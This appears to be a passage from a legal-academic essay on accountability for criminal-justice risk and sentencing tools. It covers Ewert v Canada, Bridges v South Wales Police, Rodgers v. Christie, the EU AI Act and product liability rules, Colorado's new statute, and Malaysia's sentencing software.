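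Courts normally refuse a declaration if the prisoner could use a grievance procedure instead. Ewert had filed his first grievance in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research supporting the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. It closed his complaint in 2005, saying a review was under way. Federal judges rejected his legal challenge in 2007 and his appeal in 2008, partly because they expected the review to deal with the matter. Phelan found no evidence that anyone had completed the review. Wagner thought it would be wrong to make Ewert start again after almost two decades.

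In H. L. A. Hart's terms, the service had failed in its role-responsibility even if Ewert's scores happened to be right, just as a ship's captain who never inspects the lifeboats neglects his duty even if the ship reaches port. Once Ewert gave the service good reason to doubt the tools, it also had to account for what it had done. This comes close to Duff's strict answerability, although Ewert formally kept the burden of proving the breach. The service suffered no sanction. Phelan wrote that it had not missed the problem "inadvertently", which rules out the most natural excuse, but it would be much harder to say which officials deserved blame for a failure that had lasted since 2000.

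Wagner did require the service, at a minimum, to research whether and how far the tools were biased if it wanted to keep using them. It might then have to restrict or abandon them. The Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which had intervened in the case, complained that the judges had left this research to a service with a long record of not doing it, according to Nelligan Law.

### What the prison service did next

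In a recommendation that Indigenous Watchdog reproduces, the federal prison ombudsman urged the service to respond publicly to *Ewert* in 2019–20 and to hire outside experts to test every risk tool it used on Indigenous offenders.

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, written in response to the case, concludes that there is now enough evidence to use the Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, to assess Indigenous people's risk of sexual reoffending. It reaches the opposite conclusion about a related tool, the Static-2002R. This is a good reason to test tools one at a time, since a general defence of actuarial tools or a general ban would have been wrong about one of the two.

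Progress elsewhere was slow. In 2022, the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported on the Custody Rating Scale, which the service uses to help decide whether a new prisoner needs minimum, medium or maximum security. Ewert had not challenged this tool, but the problem was similar. Hogan found that the service placed Indigenous and Black offenders at higher security levels at twice the average rate of other offenders, according to *Systemic Barriers*, a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts. The service had not validated the scale since 2012, and had never validated it for Black offenders specifically. Federal auditors had raised similar issues in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and Hogan said the service had "done little" to change the tools and practices behind these differences (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2022).

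The following year, the service published new studies guided by a panel of outside academics. The studies found that the scale still had predictive validity for Indigenous men, and *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023) found the same for Indigenous women. This is progress, but a tool can have predictive validity and still be biased. The score in the invented example above predicts well in both groups but overstates one group's risk by 15 points.

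A better scale would also solve only part of the problem, because staff often depart from it. For men, the final security level matched the scale's result in 74 per cent of new admissions and 69 per cent of returns to prison after a revoked release, according to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* (2023). Hogan's audit had linked the high security levels of Indigenous and Black prisoners to frequent overrides as well as to the scale. Her full report, *Systemic Barriers*, recommended that the service monitor the reasons for overrides, and the parliamentary committee asked for a report on those reasons and on any changes to the scale. Reporting to Parliament is a form of answerability, and it may cover patterns that no single prisoner could prove.

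Since June 2019, Parliament has required staff to consider how systemic factors, such as those behind the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in the justice system, may have affected an Indigenous offender. When assessing risk, staff may take these factors into account only if doing so could lower the risk level. Nearly six years later, the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) described a tool to guide front-line staff on Indigenous social history as still "under development".

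Aileen Michel and another prisoner also sought damages over the Custody Rating Scale, on behalf of Indigenous women whom they said it had placed at too high a security level. In 2023, Justice Aylen of the Federal Court refused to let them sue as a group. The judge accepted that the women's claims all raised the question of whether the scale predicted well for them, but thought that answering it would not settle any of the claims. Wardens classify each prisoner using many pieces of information, and the service had sometimes put Michel at a lower level than the one indicated by her score. In March 2025, the Federal Court of Appeal (2025) agreed that the claim contained too few facts, but allowed Michel to rewrite it and apply again.

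Ewert relied on a failure to do research, which was the same for every Indigenous prisoner. Michel, by contrast, was seeking compensation for a tool's effects on particular women, so the warden's part in each decision became an obstacle to the claim.

Neither case sets a rule for sentencing. The Act's accuracy duty binds the prison service, not judges. But if a prosecutor relies on an Indigenous defendant's PCL-R score, the defence can point to the evidence in *Ewert* and ask what research supports its use. Under Canada's Criminal Code, judges must also pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders when considering alternatives to prison. This gives them another reason to be careful with such a score.

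### Taking advice without giving up the decision

The Canadian ruling depended on the words of one statute, but common-law courts also have more general rules about public powers. A body given a power by statute must normally exercise it itself, unless the statute allows it to delegate. In the English case *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended dockers. The suspensions were void because the power to discipline the dockers belonged to the local board, which could not delegate it to the manager.

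A body can also break the rules while keeping the decision in its own name. In *H. Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The English High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. Lawyers call the housing minister's error fettering a discretion. He could have given his colleague's objection great weight, but he had to remain willing to reach a different conclusion.

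A prison warden who always adopted the level suggested by a risk tool would make the same mistake, even if she signed every form and could override the tool. A high rate of agreement with the tool would be weak evidence of this mistake, since she might have thought about each case before agreeing. A policy that forbade overrides, or a warden's admission that she never considered one, would be better evidence.

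The Wisconsin justices made a similar distinction in *Loomis*, a criminal procedure case rather than an administrative law one. They allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to treat it as decisive. In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly reads the ruling as an attempt to let the tool inform a judge's moral judgement without replacing it. He suspects the compromise may not last, because people tend to defer to automated advice.

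### The supplier's secrets: R (Bridges) v South Wales Police

A supplier may refuse to help an agency check its tool. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales dealt with this problem in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras and facial-recognition software in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, argued among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities.

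The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of the faces it had used to train the software. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that it did not enable the police to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

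The police pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not think this was enough, because the duty concerned the steps the force took before and while using the software, and because people also make mistakes in recognising faces. A prison service could expect the same answer if it argued that research was unnecessary because a warden could override a score.

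In *Bridges*, as in *Ewert*, the judges found a breach without finding that the technology was biased, and they granted a declaration. The obstacle in Canada was missing research, but in Wales the supplier also kept information about its technology secret. An agency can often check a tool despite such secrecy, because it can compare the tool's results with what later happens without seeing the code. It can also write a right to disclosure and outside testing into the contract. If a supplier refuses all of this, an agency under a duty like the one in *Bridges* may have to buy a different product.

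### Do risk tools hand sentencing policy to developers?

*Privatizing Sentencing*, a 2019 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, takes the idea of delegation further. It argues that American states have inadvertently given private developers an outsized role in individual sentences. On this account, the power goes to the people who design the algorithm, not to the algorithm itself. Developers make policy choices and keep them private, and judges who cannot examine those choices are likely to depend on them more. The US Constitution does not restrain private developers in the way it restrains judges and officials.

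A technical setting can be a policy choice. Suppose a developer decides that failing to flag one person who reoffends is as bad as wrongly flagging three who do not. For someone whose chance of reoffending is *p*, the expected harm of not flagging him is 3*p*, and the expected harm of flagging him is 1 − *p*. Flagging him is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 25 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A man with a 40 per cent chance of reoffending is therefore "high risk" under the first setting but not under the second, although the forecast is the same. Choosing between the settings requires a judgment about how much liberty to give up for safety, which cannot be made on statistical grounds alone.

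State laws differ in how much influence they give these choices. According to *Privatizing Sentencing*, Kentucky requires judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, while Louisiana permits courts to use one. Tennessee requires the tool to be "validated", but some jurisdictions have met such requirements with outdated or unsubstantiated studies. The note calls on legislators to strengthen these laws so that judges can understand the scores and apply them properly. Its argument rests on the private delegation doctrine, which limits how far American governments can give public power to private parties. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for their competitors.

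The obvious reply is that a developer only gives advice. The coal producers in *Carter Coal* could bind their competitors, but COMPAS's developer could not send Eric Loomis to prison. The US Supreme Court upheld a different coal scheme four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Producers proposed minimum prices to a public commission, which could approve, reject or change them, so the producers remained subordinate to it. The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company estimated how much money a telephone subsidy fund needed and a federal agency made the final decision.

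Under these cases, a constitutional challenge to most risk scores looks weak, because a judge who may disregard the score keeps her power to sentence. On Cane's view, she also remains responsible, because the authority is hers. The challenge would be stronger where the score itself has legal effects. In the Kansas case of John Walls, the court could not order the stricter form of probation supervision unless the tool rated him at moderate risk or higher. If a developer alone had chosen the cut-off for "moderate", it would in effect have written part of the sentencing rule.

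But the reply does not fully answer the critics' worry about influence. The coal commission could examine a proposed price and change it. A judge who knows neither the weights nor the reasons for a cut-off can only accept the score, guess how much to discount it, or ignore it, and she is unlikely to have time to do much more in a single case. The agency is better placed to supervise the developer because it can examine the cut-offs once for everybody, before any court sees a score. It could require the company to supply estimated probabilities without labels. The agency could then decide what chance of reoffending counts as "high" and publish its reasons.

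## The developer and the question of who pays: Rodgers v. Christie

June Rodgers wanted damages from the organisation that had designed a risk tool, whereas Eric Loomis, Glenn Rodríguez and Jeffrey Ewert had wanted a decision or a record corrected. Her complaint was also the reverse of theirs, because she believed that the tool had rated a dangerous man too low and that her son had died as a result.

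### The release of Jules Black

In January 2017, New Jersey largely replaced money bail with a system based on risk. Judges must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure that a defendant comes to court, does not endanger anyone and does not obstruct the case. To help them, the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had developed. The PSA applies a formula to nine factors from a defendant's court records to score the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime. A separate framework turns the scores into proposed conditions of release. The judge must consider the scores and the proposal, but may reject the proposal.

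In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey summarised Rodgers's allegations. State police arrested Jules Black on 5 April 2017 and charged him with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. He was released the next day without having to post bail because his PSA score was low. Three days later, he murdered Rodgers's 26-year-old son, Christian.

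Rodgers sued the foundation, its former vice-president Anne Milgram, Governor Chris Christie and the state's attorney general. Christie and the attorney general were out of the case before any court ruled on the claim against the foundation, although the governor's name stayed in the title of the appeal. Rodgers's main claim relied on the New Jersey Products Liability Act, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out warning signs such as firearm possession and sex crimes.

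To prove the formula defective, Rodgers would have needed evidence about the formula as a whole, for example that counting firearm charges would have improved its forecasts. One murder could not prove a defect. According to the complaint, courts released about 18,000 people on non-monetary conditions in the first half of 2017. If one in a thousand of them had committed a serious violent crime, there would have been about 18 such crimes, even if every score had been sound.

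### What the two courts decided

The courts never weighed that evidence. The district judge dismissed the case on legal grounds in June 2019, and the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal for narrower reasons in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020).

| Issue | District court (2019) | Third Circuit (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the PSA a product? | No. It is not tangible or similar to a tangible item, and the foundation does not distribute it commercially | Agreed |
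| Is it protected speech? | Yes. Tort liability does not apply to information and guidance of this kind | Held only that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns |
| Could it be the legal cause of the death? | Not on the facts alleged, because a judge had discretion over the release | Did not decide |

Both courts took their definition of a product from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The definition covers tangible goods distributed commercially, and other items, such as electricity, whose distribution and use are similar enough. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, thought a formula for estimating risk was not "remotely" similar. Rodgers had not contested the finding that the foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, so she lost that point by default. A company that sells its tool could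 not use that part of the ruling, but could still argue that a formula is information rather than a product.

Neither decision is strong authority. The Third Circuit marked its opinion non-precedential, which means it does not bind later panels of the same court. Krause was also predicting how New Jersey's supreme court would read a state law, because that court had never answered the question.

The district judge's remark about free speech was broader than necessary. The Restatement passage he cited concerns strict liability for information, not every kind of tort claim. American courts have also distinguished ideas from technical aids. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. But the judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts,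 which they likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might, like the charts, count as a product.

A risk formula seems closer to a pilot's chart than to a book about mushrooms, because staff enter facts, get a number and are not supposed to debate it. The comparison is imperfect, though, since a pilot can prove that a chart misplaced a mountain, but nobody can prove from one case that a probability was wrong.

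Neither court decided whether a developer owes the public a duty of care. Rodgers accepted that her other claims depended on the product claim. Another claimant could argue that if the PSA is not a product, the product liability statute should not bar an ordinary negligence claim. She would then have to prove that the developer was careless and show that the law should impose a duty on it.

### Does a judge's decision break the chain?

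The district judge added that a judge's discretion over detention "in every case, creates an obstacle for finding proximate cause", the legal limit on how far liability extends. He reasoned that New Jersey judges must weigh many factors besides the PSA and have complete discretion to reject the recommendation based on it.

This does not show that the score made no contribution. If Black went free because his score was low, the score was a cause of his release on both the "but for" and the NESS tests, and the judge's decision was the next step. If the judge would have released him anyway, the score fails the "but for" test for a reason unrelated to discretion. The district judge was applying a rule about who should pay, which needs its own justification.

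Hart offers only limited support for it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), he and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks a causal chain. If one man drops a cigarette in the bracken and a stranger pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger causes the forest fire. But Hart and Honoré distinguished cases in which one person gives another a reason to act. Someone who gives false directions contributes to the wrong turn through the driver's choice to follow them. A judge who trusts a defective score is much like the driver, because her decision is free but not fully informed.

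The US Supreme Court has also refused to let a judge's decision shield the person who prompted it. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a state trooper had applied for arrest warrants on thin evidence, and a judge had signed them. A lower court thought the judge's signature had broken the causal chain between the application and the arrests. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that people are responsible for the natural consequences of their actions, and that an arrest is a natural consequence of applying for a warrant. But the trooper had a duty not to apply without good grounds, and it is unclear what duty a developer has to people it will never meet.

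A private recommendation can lead to liability too. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), officials had written glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil said that he molested her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials, even though the new school had made its own decision to hire him. But those officials allegedly knew about the complaints, whereas the foundation knew nothing about Black and had published a general formula without vouching for anyone.

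The killing itself is a better reason than the judge's discretion to doubt proximate cause. If the allegations are true, Black acted deliberately, and nobody had advised him to do it. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a parolee killed a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The US Supreme Court held that her death was too remote from the parole decision for the officials to be liable under federal civil-rights law. It noted that the parolee was independent of the board and that there was no sign that she in particular was in danger. Christian Rodgers was killed days rather than months after Black's release, but the Court's other points would apply to his death too.

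A prisoner who stays locked up because of a high score would not face that difficulty, because only the judge's decision, and no crime by a third person, comes between the score and the harm. If other courts adopted the district judge's reasoning, it would therefore matter most to defendants who lose their liberty, who were not parties to this case.

The rule is also too strong to apply in every case, because it suits some defects better than others. Rodgers complained that the PSA ignored firearm possession, but the judge at the release hearing could see that Black was charged with a firearm offense and could easily correct for the omission. She could not have corrected for a coding mistake that halved every score, or for bias in secret weights. A fairer rule would depend on whether the judge knew, or could have found out, about the defect, and whether the score changed her decision.

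The day after the dismissal, Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, highlighted the finding that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision" (*Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed*, 2019). The district judge based this finding on the statute and on earlier opinions describing how the system should work. How much judges actually depend on recommendations is a question of fact, and a claimant would struggle to prove it in an individual case because American courts rarely let lawyers question a judge about how she reached a decision. The best evidence would usually be the reasons she gave at the time, so a duty to give reasons is useful even to someone who wants to sue only the developer.

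### Why Rodgers could not sue the judge

Rodgers did not sue the judge who released Black, and such a suit would have failed. In *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), the US Supreme Court held that judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, because they must be free to act on their own convictions without fearing the consequences for themselves. It extended this immunity to civil-rights claims in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967). The justices reasoned that judges have to decide controversial cases that will often leave the losers angry, and that the threat of lawsuits would make judges timid. A party who thinks a judge was wrong can appeal.

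Judicial immunity is very broad. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to speak for the girl, who believed she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that he was immune. A judge loses the immunity only if she acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction or does something that is not a judicial act. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Court held that a judge had no absolute immunity for dismissing a probation officer, because he had acted as an employer. A judge who buys a risk tool for her court might likewise be acting as an administrator. But if she adopted it through court rules, a separate immunity for legislative acts could protect her.

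Courts have extended judges' immunity to officials whose work is closely tied to judging, a protection called quasi-judicial immunity. In *Demoran v. Witt* (1986), the Ninth Circuit held that probation officers were absolutely immune for preparing presentence reports, even if a defendant accused them of bad faith. The officers gather facts for the judge, and if they feared lawsuits they might leave out unfavourable ones. The defendant can also dispute the report before the judge relies on it. The Second Circuit reached the same result in *Dorman v. Higgins* (1987).

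This reasoning is more convincing for an officer's opinion than for a typing error. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because recording what people say does not require the kind of judgement that judges exercise. An assessor who copies a list of convictions into a form is doing similar work. But the Second Circuit continued to protect probation officers who write presentence reports in *Hili v. Sciarrotta* (1998), and a court could well treat the form as part of the report.

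Prison staff have weaker protection. In *Cleavinger v. Saxner* (1985), the Supreme Court gave members of a prison disciplinary committee only qualified immunity, which officials lose if they violate a clearly established right. The members worked for the prison and lacked a judge's independence. The coordinator who ticked "yes" on Glenn Rodríguez's form was also a prison employee, so he might not have had absolute immunity. The commissioners who refused parole probably had it, since federal appeals courts generally treat parole decisions like judges' decisions.

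Suing the agency instead is no easier. The Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that a state department is not a "person" under the main federal civil-rights statute, so the statute does not make it liable for damages. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a prisoner generally cannot claim damages for an unlawful sentence until a court or another authority has set the sentence aside.

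All these rules remove only legal liability, so an immune judge may still be to blame. The rationale for immunity is that the public is better off if judges cannot be made to pay damages, even when they have done wrong. It also assumes that appeals will correct mistakes, which helps defendants more than victims. A defendant can appeal a sentence that is too long, but June Rodgers was not a party to Black's case and could not appeal his release.

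A developer does not share a judge's immunity merely because the judge used its tool. In *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against private parties who had allegedly bribed a judge, although the judge was immune. In *Rodgers v. Christie*, the foundation that developed the tool won because the courts found that the tool was not a product, and the district judge also found that it was not the legal cause of the harm.

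### Who is left to pay

Rodgers claimed that the foundation, the officials who adopted its tool, the judge and Black all contributed to her son's death. The judge had to decide whether to release Black but was immune from suit. The foundation was not immune, but it owed Rodgers nothing under the statute she relied on. She could sue Black, but a man facing a murder charge is unlikely to be able to pay much. Each result follows from a separate rule with its own justification, but together they probably left her with no one who was both liable and able to pay.

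The foundation and the judge who released Black may both have acted reasonably. Neither court examined how the foundation had designed the PSA or what the judge knew, so we cannot infer from the dismissal that someone escaped deserved blame. But because the case was dismissed early, the foundation never had to explain under oath why the formula left out firearm charges, and Rodgers lost a chance at that explanation as well as at compensation.

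Some remedies remain, including New Jersey's public fund for victims of violent crime, which, like those in other states, pays without anyone having to prove fault. State officials can also change the framework that turns PSA scores into proposed conditions, so that a firearm charge leads to closer supervision whatever the score. This change would not help Rodgers, but it might prevent a similar death, and officials can make it without the foundation.

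The main remedy for a defendant whose score was too high is a new decision, through a fresh detention hearing or an appeal against his sentence, but he usually cannot get back the time he has already served. Most American statutes that compensate people for wrongful imprisonment require innocence, so they do not cover a guilty man who served too long. English law shows how a state can pay without making the judge personally liable. The Human Rights Act 1998 allows damages against the Crown for some judicial acts done in good faith, chiefly where they led to unlawful detention. The right is narrow, since detention is not unlawful merely because an appeal court later shortens the sentence.

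An agency may also be able to sue a developer for breach of contract if the developer promised a certain level of accuracy and the tool fell short. Any damages would go to the agency, not the prisoner.

### New laws in Europe and Colorado

Lawmakers have since written rules that directly address software, developers or both. These rules differ in whether they could apply to a tool used at sentencing.

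| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Could it cover a sentencing tool? | Could it pay the person harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but most duties for high-risk justice tools start on 2 December 2027 | Yes | No, it relies mainly on duties and fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | Possibly, if a developer supplies it commercially | Yes for death or injury, not for lost liberty alone |
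| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in October 2025 | Probably not, if the tool only advised a judge | It never became law |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Signed, due to apply from 1 January 2027 | No | Only through existing claims, none of them about sentencing |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the subject. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also includes systems that assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, when used by authorities such as prison services that carry out criminal penalties. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts about someone's offending.

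The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, test accuracy, and supply instructions that users can understand. Agencies must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Once these rules apply, anyone seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask the agency or court that used the system to explain what part the system played. Several people in the chain will then have a defined task and a duty to answer, but the Act does not give a prisoner damages, and fines for breaking the rules go to public funds.

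The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), reports that amendments moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervisory arrangements. There may also be disputes about which tools the Act covers. It excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, but a points formula whose weights statisticians derived from data is harder to classify.

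The product directive bears directly on the *Rodgers* ruling. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it online, and the developer counts as its manufacturer. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Tools on the market before the December date stay under the old rules.

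Information is still not a product under the directive, so a developer could try the foundation's argument in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the older directive in a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A program that calculates a risk score is software, but the score is information, and the courts will have to decide whether the program or the score caused the harm. The directive's recitals refer to damage that software causes "through its execution", which favours the claimant. A nine-factor formula that staff work out on paper would be much harder to bring under the directive.

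Liability under the directive also depends on how the tool is supplied to the agency. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a free product can still be part of a business and so fall under the directive. A charity that publishes its code might be exempt, while a company selling a secret model would not be. It is less clear how courts would treat a justice ministry that builds a tool for its own prisons.

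The directive makes claims considerably easier to prove than the American law that Rodgers and Loomis faced. A claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the developer, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it, and the developer can then try to rebut that presumption. Warnings alone also cannot make a defective product safe, so cautions like those in Wisconsin's presentence reports would not be a complete defence.

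The contribution of a third party does not reduce the developer's liability either. If a software defect and a judge's mistake both caused an injury, the developer would still owe full damages. But the claimant must prove that the defect helped cause the injury, and the directive does not forbid a national court from finding that someone's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. The directive weakens the reasoning in *Rodgers* without clearly ruling it out.

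A claimant like Rodgers might also benefit from a provision about products meant to prevent damage. Under it, a smoke alarm's failure to sound during a fire counts towards a finding that the alarm was defective. A pretrial risk tool is also meant partly to protect the public, but a low score does not guarantee safety in the way a silent alarm is supposed to.

Prisoners would gain much less. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, and an unnecessary year in prison is not on the list. A prisoner who developed diagnosed depression could claim for the illness and the income he lost because of it, but not for the year itself.

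This imbalance could distort the tools. Suppose a developer may have to compensate the victims of people it rated too low, but never pays people it rated too high. If it cared only about liability, its safest course would be to rate everyone as high risk. Agencies would reject a tool that did this openly, but a modest upward shift in the scores would be easy to miss. Lawmakers who want to make developers liable for deaths after release should also consider the time people serve unnecessarily.

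The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts hearing fault-based claims order evidence from AI providers and presume causation in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog reported in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal probably made little difference to sentencing, because the recitals to the 2022 proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice that a person took into account before acting. The Commission reasoned that people can trace such harm to the human decision in the ordinary way, which is close to the district judge's view in *Rodgers*. In October 2026, European lawmakers were arguing over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist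 allies clash over AI liability rules*.

Colorado has taken almost the opposite view of human decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision. A score meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice. When someone brings a discrimination claim over such a decision, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, the organisation using the tool. If the court assigns the developer 30 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss, the developer's share is $30,000. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer had intended or agreed, and neither can use a contract to shift its share of the damages to the other.

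The law does not cover sentencing. It applies to education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, and a prison sentence would be hard to classify as a government service. It also gives people no new right to sue. Its start date is not quite certain. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), says a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it, and Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), says the attorney general must finish writing the rules first.

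Extending Colorado's approach to sentencing would raise two problems. First, people may divide fault unreliably. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that mock jurors who first blamed an AI system often moved some of that blame to its user or the victim. Second, immunity could limit what an injured person can collect. Suppose a faulty score costs a prisoner $100,000, and a jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the agency, 20 per cent on the judge and 30 per cent on the developer. If the agency and the judge are immune and each party owes only its own share, he can collect $30,000 at most. Lawmakers could make up the rest by having the state pay the agency's and the judge's shares, which would leave the judge as free to decide as she is now.

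## Tools that propose or draft the sentence: Malaysia, China and Argentina

A judge who uses COMPAS still has to decide how many months in prison, if any, a high score warrants. In 2020, courts in Malaysia began using software that proposes the number of months. In 2025, a judge in Argentina convicted a man in a judgment that contained text from a language model, a program that generates writing in response to instructions. Tools like these do part of the judge's task, so it is harder to tell from the result whether the judge has done that part too. China's highest court has dealt with this by making the judge responsible, whatever the software proposed.

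### Malaysia's sentencing software

The judiciary of the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak developed its sentencing tool with the company Sarawak Information Systems and built it into the courts' electronic case system, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*. The tool covered only two offences, which The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) lists as drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. The data came from cases that courts in the two states registered between 2014 and 2019.

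Disruptive Tech Asia reported that, for each new case, someone enters facts such as the age of the accused and the type and weight of the drug. The software analyses them alongside earlier cases and proposes a sentence within a few minutes. According to GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI*, "responsibility is now on the AI" to go through past case files, which judges used to do themselves. In Hart's terms, the software has taken over this task without taking on the role-responsibility.

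Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the tool on 19 February 2020 in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020). The Chief Justice of Malaysia was watching. One defendant, Christopher Divingson Moinol, who was 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to drug possession. The tool's recommendation of nine months in prison appeared on a huge screen in the courtroom, and Kakayun imposed that sentence, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*. The other defendant, Denis Modili, had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool proposed ten months and Kakayun gave him twelve, according to Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence sentence two cases*.

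Neither sentence shows how much the software influenced Kakayun. She might have chosen nine months for Moinol without any help. She departed from the recommendation in Modili's case, but without seeing it she might have given him six months or eighteen.

BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reported that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, looked at more cases and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors and others gave heavier ones, so they evidently did not treat the recommendations as orders. But exact agreement is a demanding test when the recommendation is a number of months. A magistrate who gives twelve months instead of ten has overridden the tool, although she may have accepted most of what it proposed.

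The institute also thought that five years of cases was a limited basis for the software. More cases would help, but they would not make up for a relevant factor missing from the data. Suppose magistrates used to give four months to defendants who had started drug treatment and twelve months to those who had not, and that half the defendants were in each group. If nobody recorded treatment in the data, the software can do no better than propose the average, eight months, for everyone. However many cases it has, that is four months too long for half of them and too short for the rest. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, promised that the tool would "lead to consistency of sentencing", according to SoyaCincau (2020). These recommendations would be consistent but wrong for every defendant. A magistrate could correct them only if she knew that the calculation left out treatment.

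It is also hard to say what a correct recommendation would be. An agency can check a risk tool by waiting to see who reoffends, but nothing that happens later will show whether Moinol deserved nine months. The developer can measure how closely the recommendations match past sentences. But if magistrates were too harsh on people with tiny amounts of drugs between 2014 and 2019, a tool that matched their sentences perfectly would be too harsh as well.

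A magistrate who adopts the recommendation can still give a respectable reason, that courts usually impose about nine months in similar cases. Lawyers often argue from precedent this way. But a defence lawyer can read a precedent and point out how it differs from her client's case, which she can't do with a bare number. For the defence to challenge the magistrate's reason, the court would have to show it which earlier cases the recommendation was based on and which facts about them the software used.

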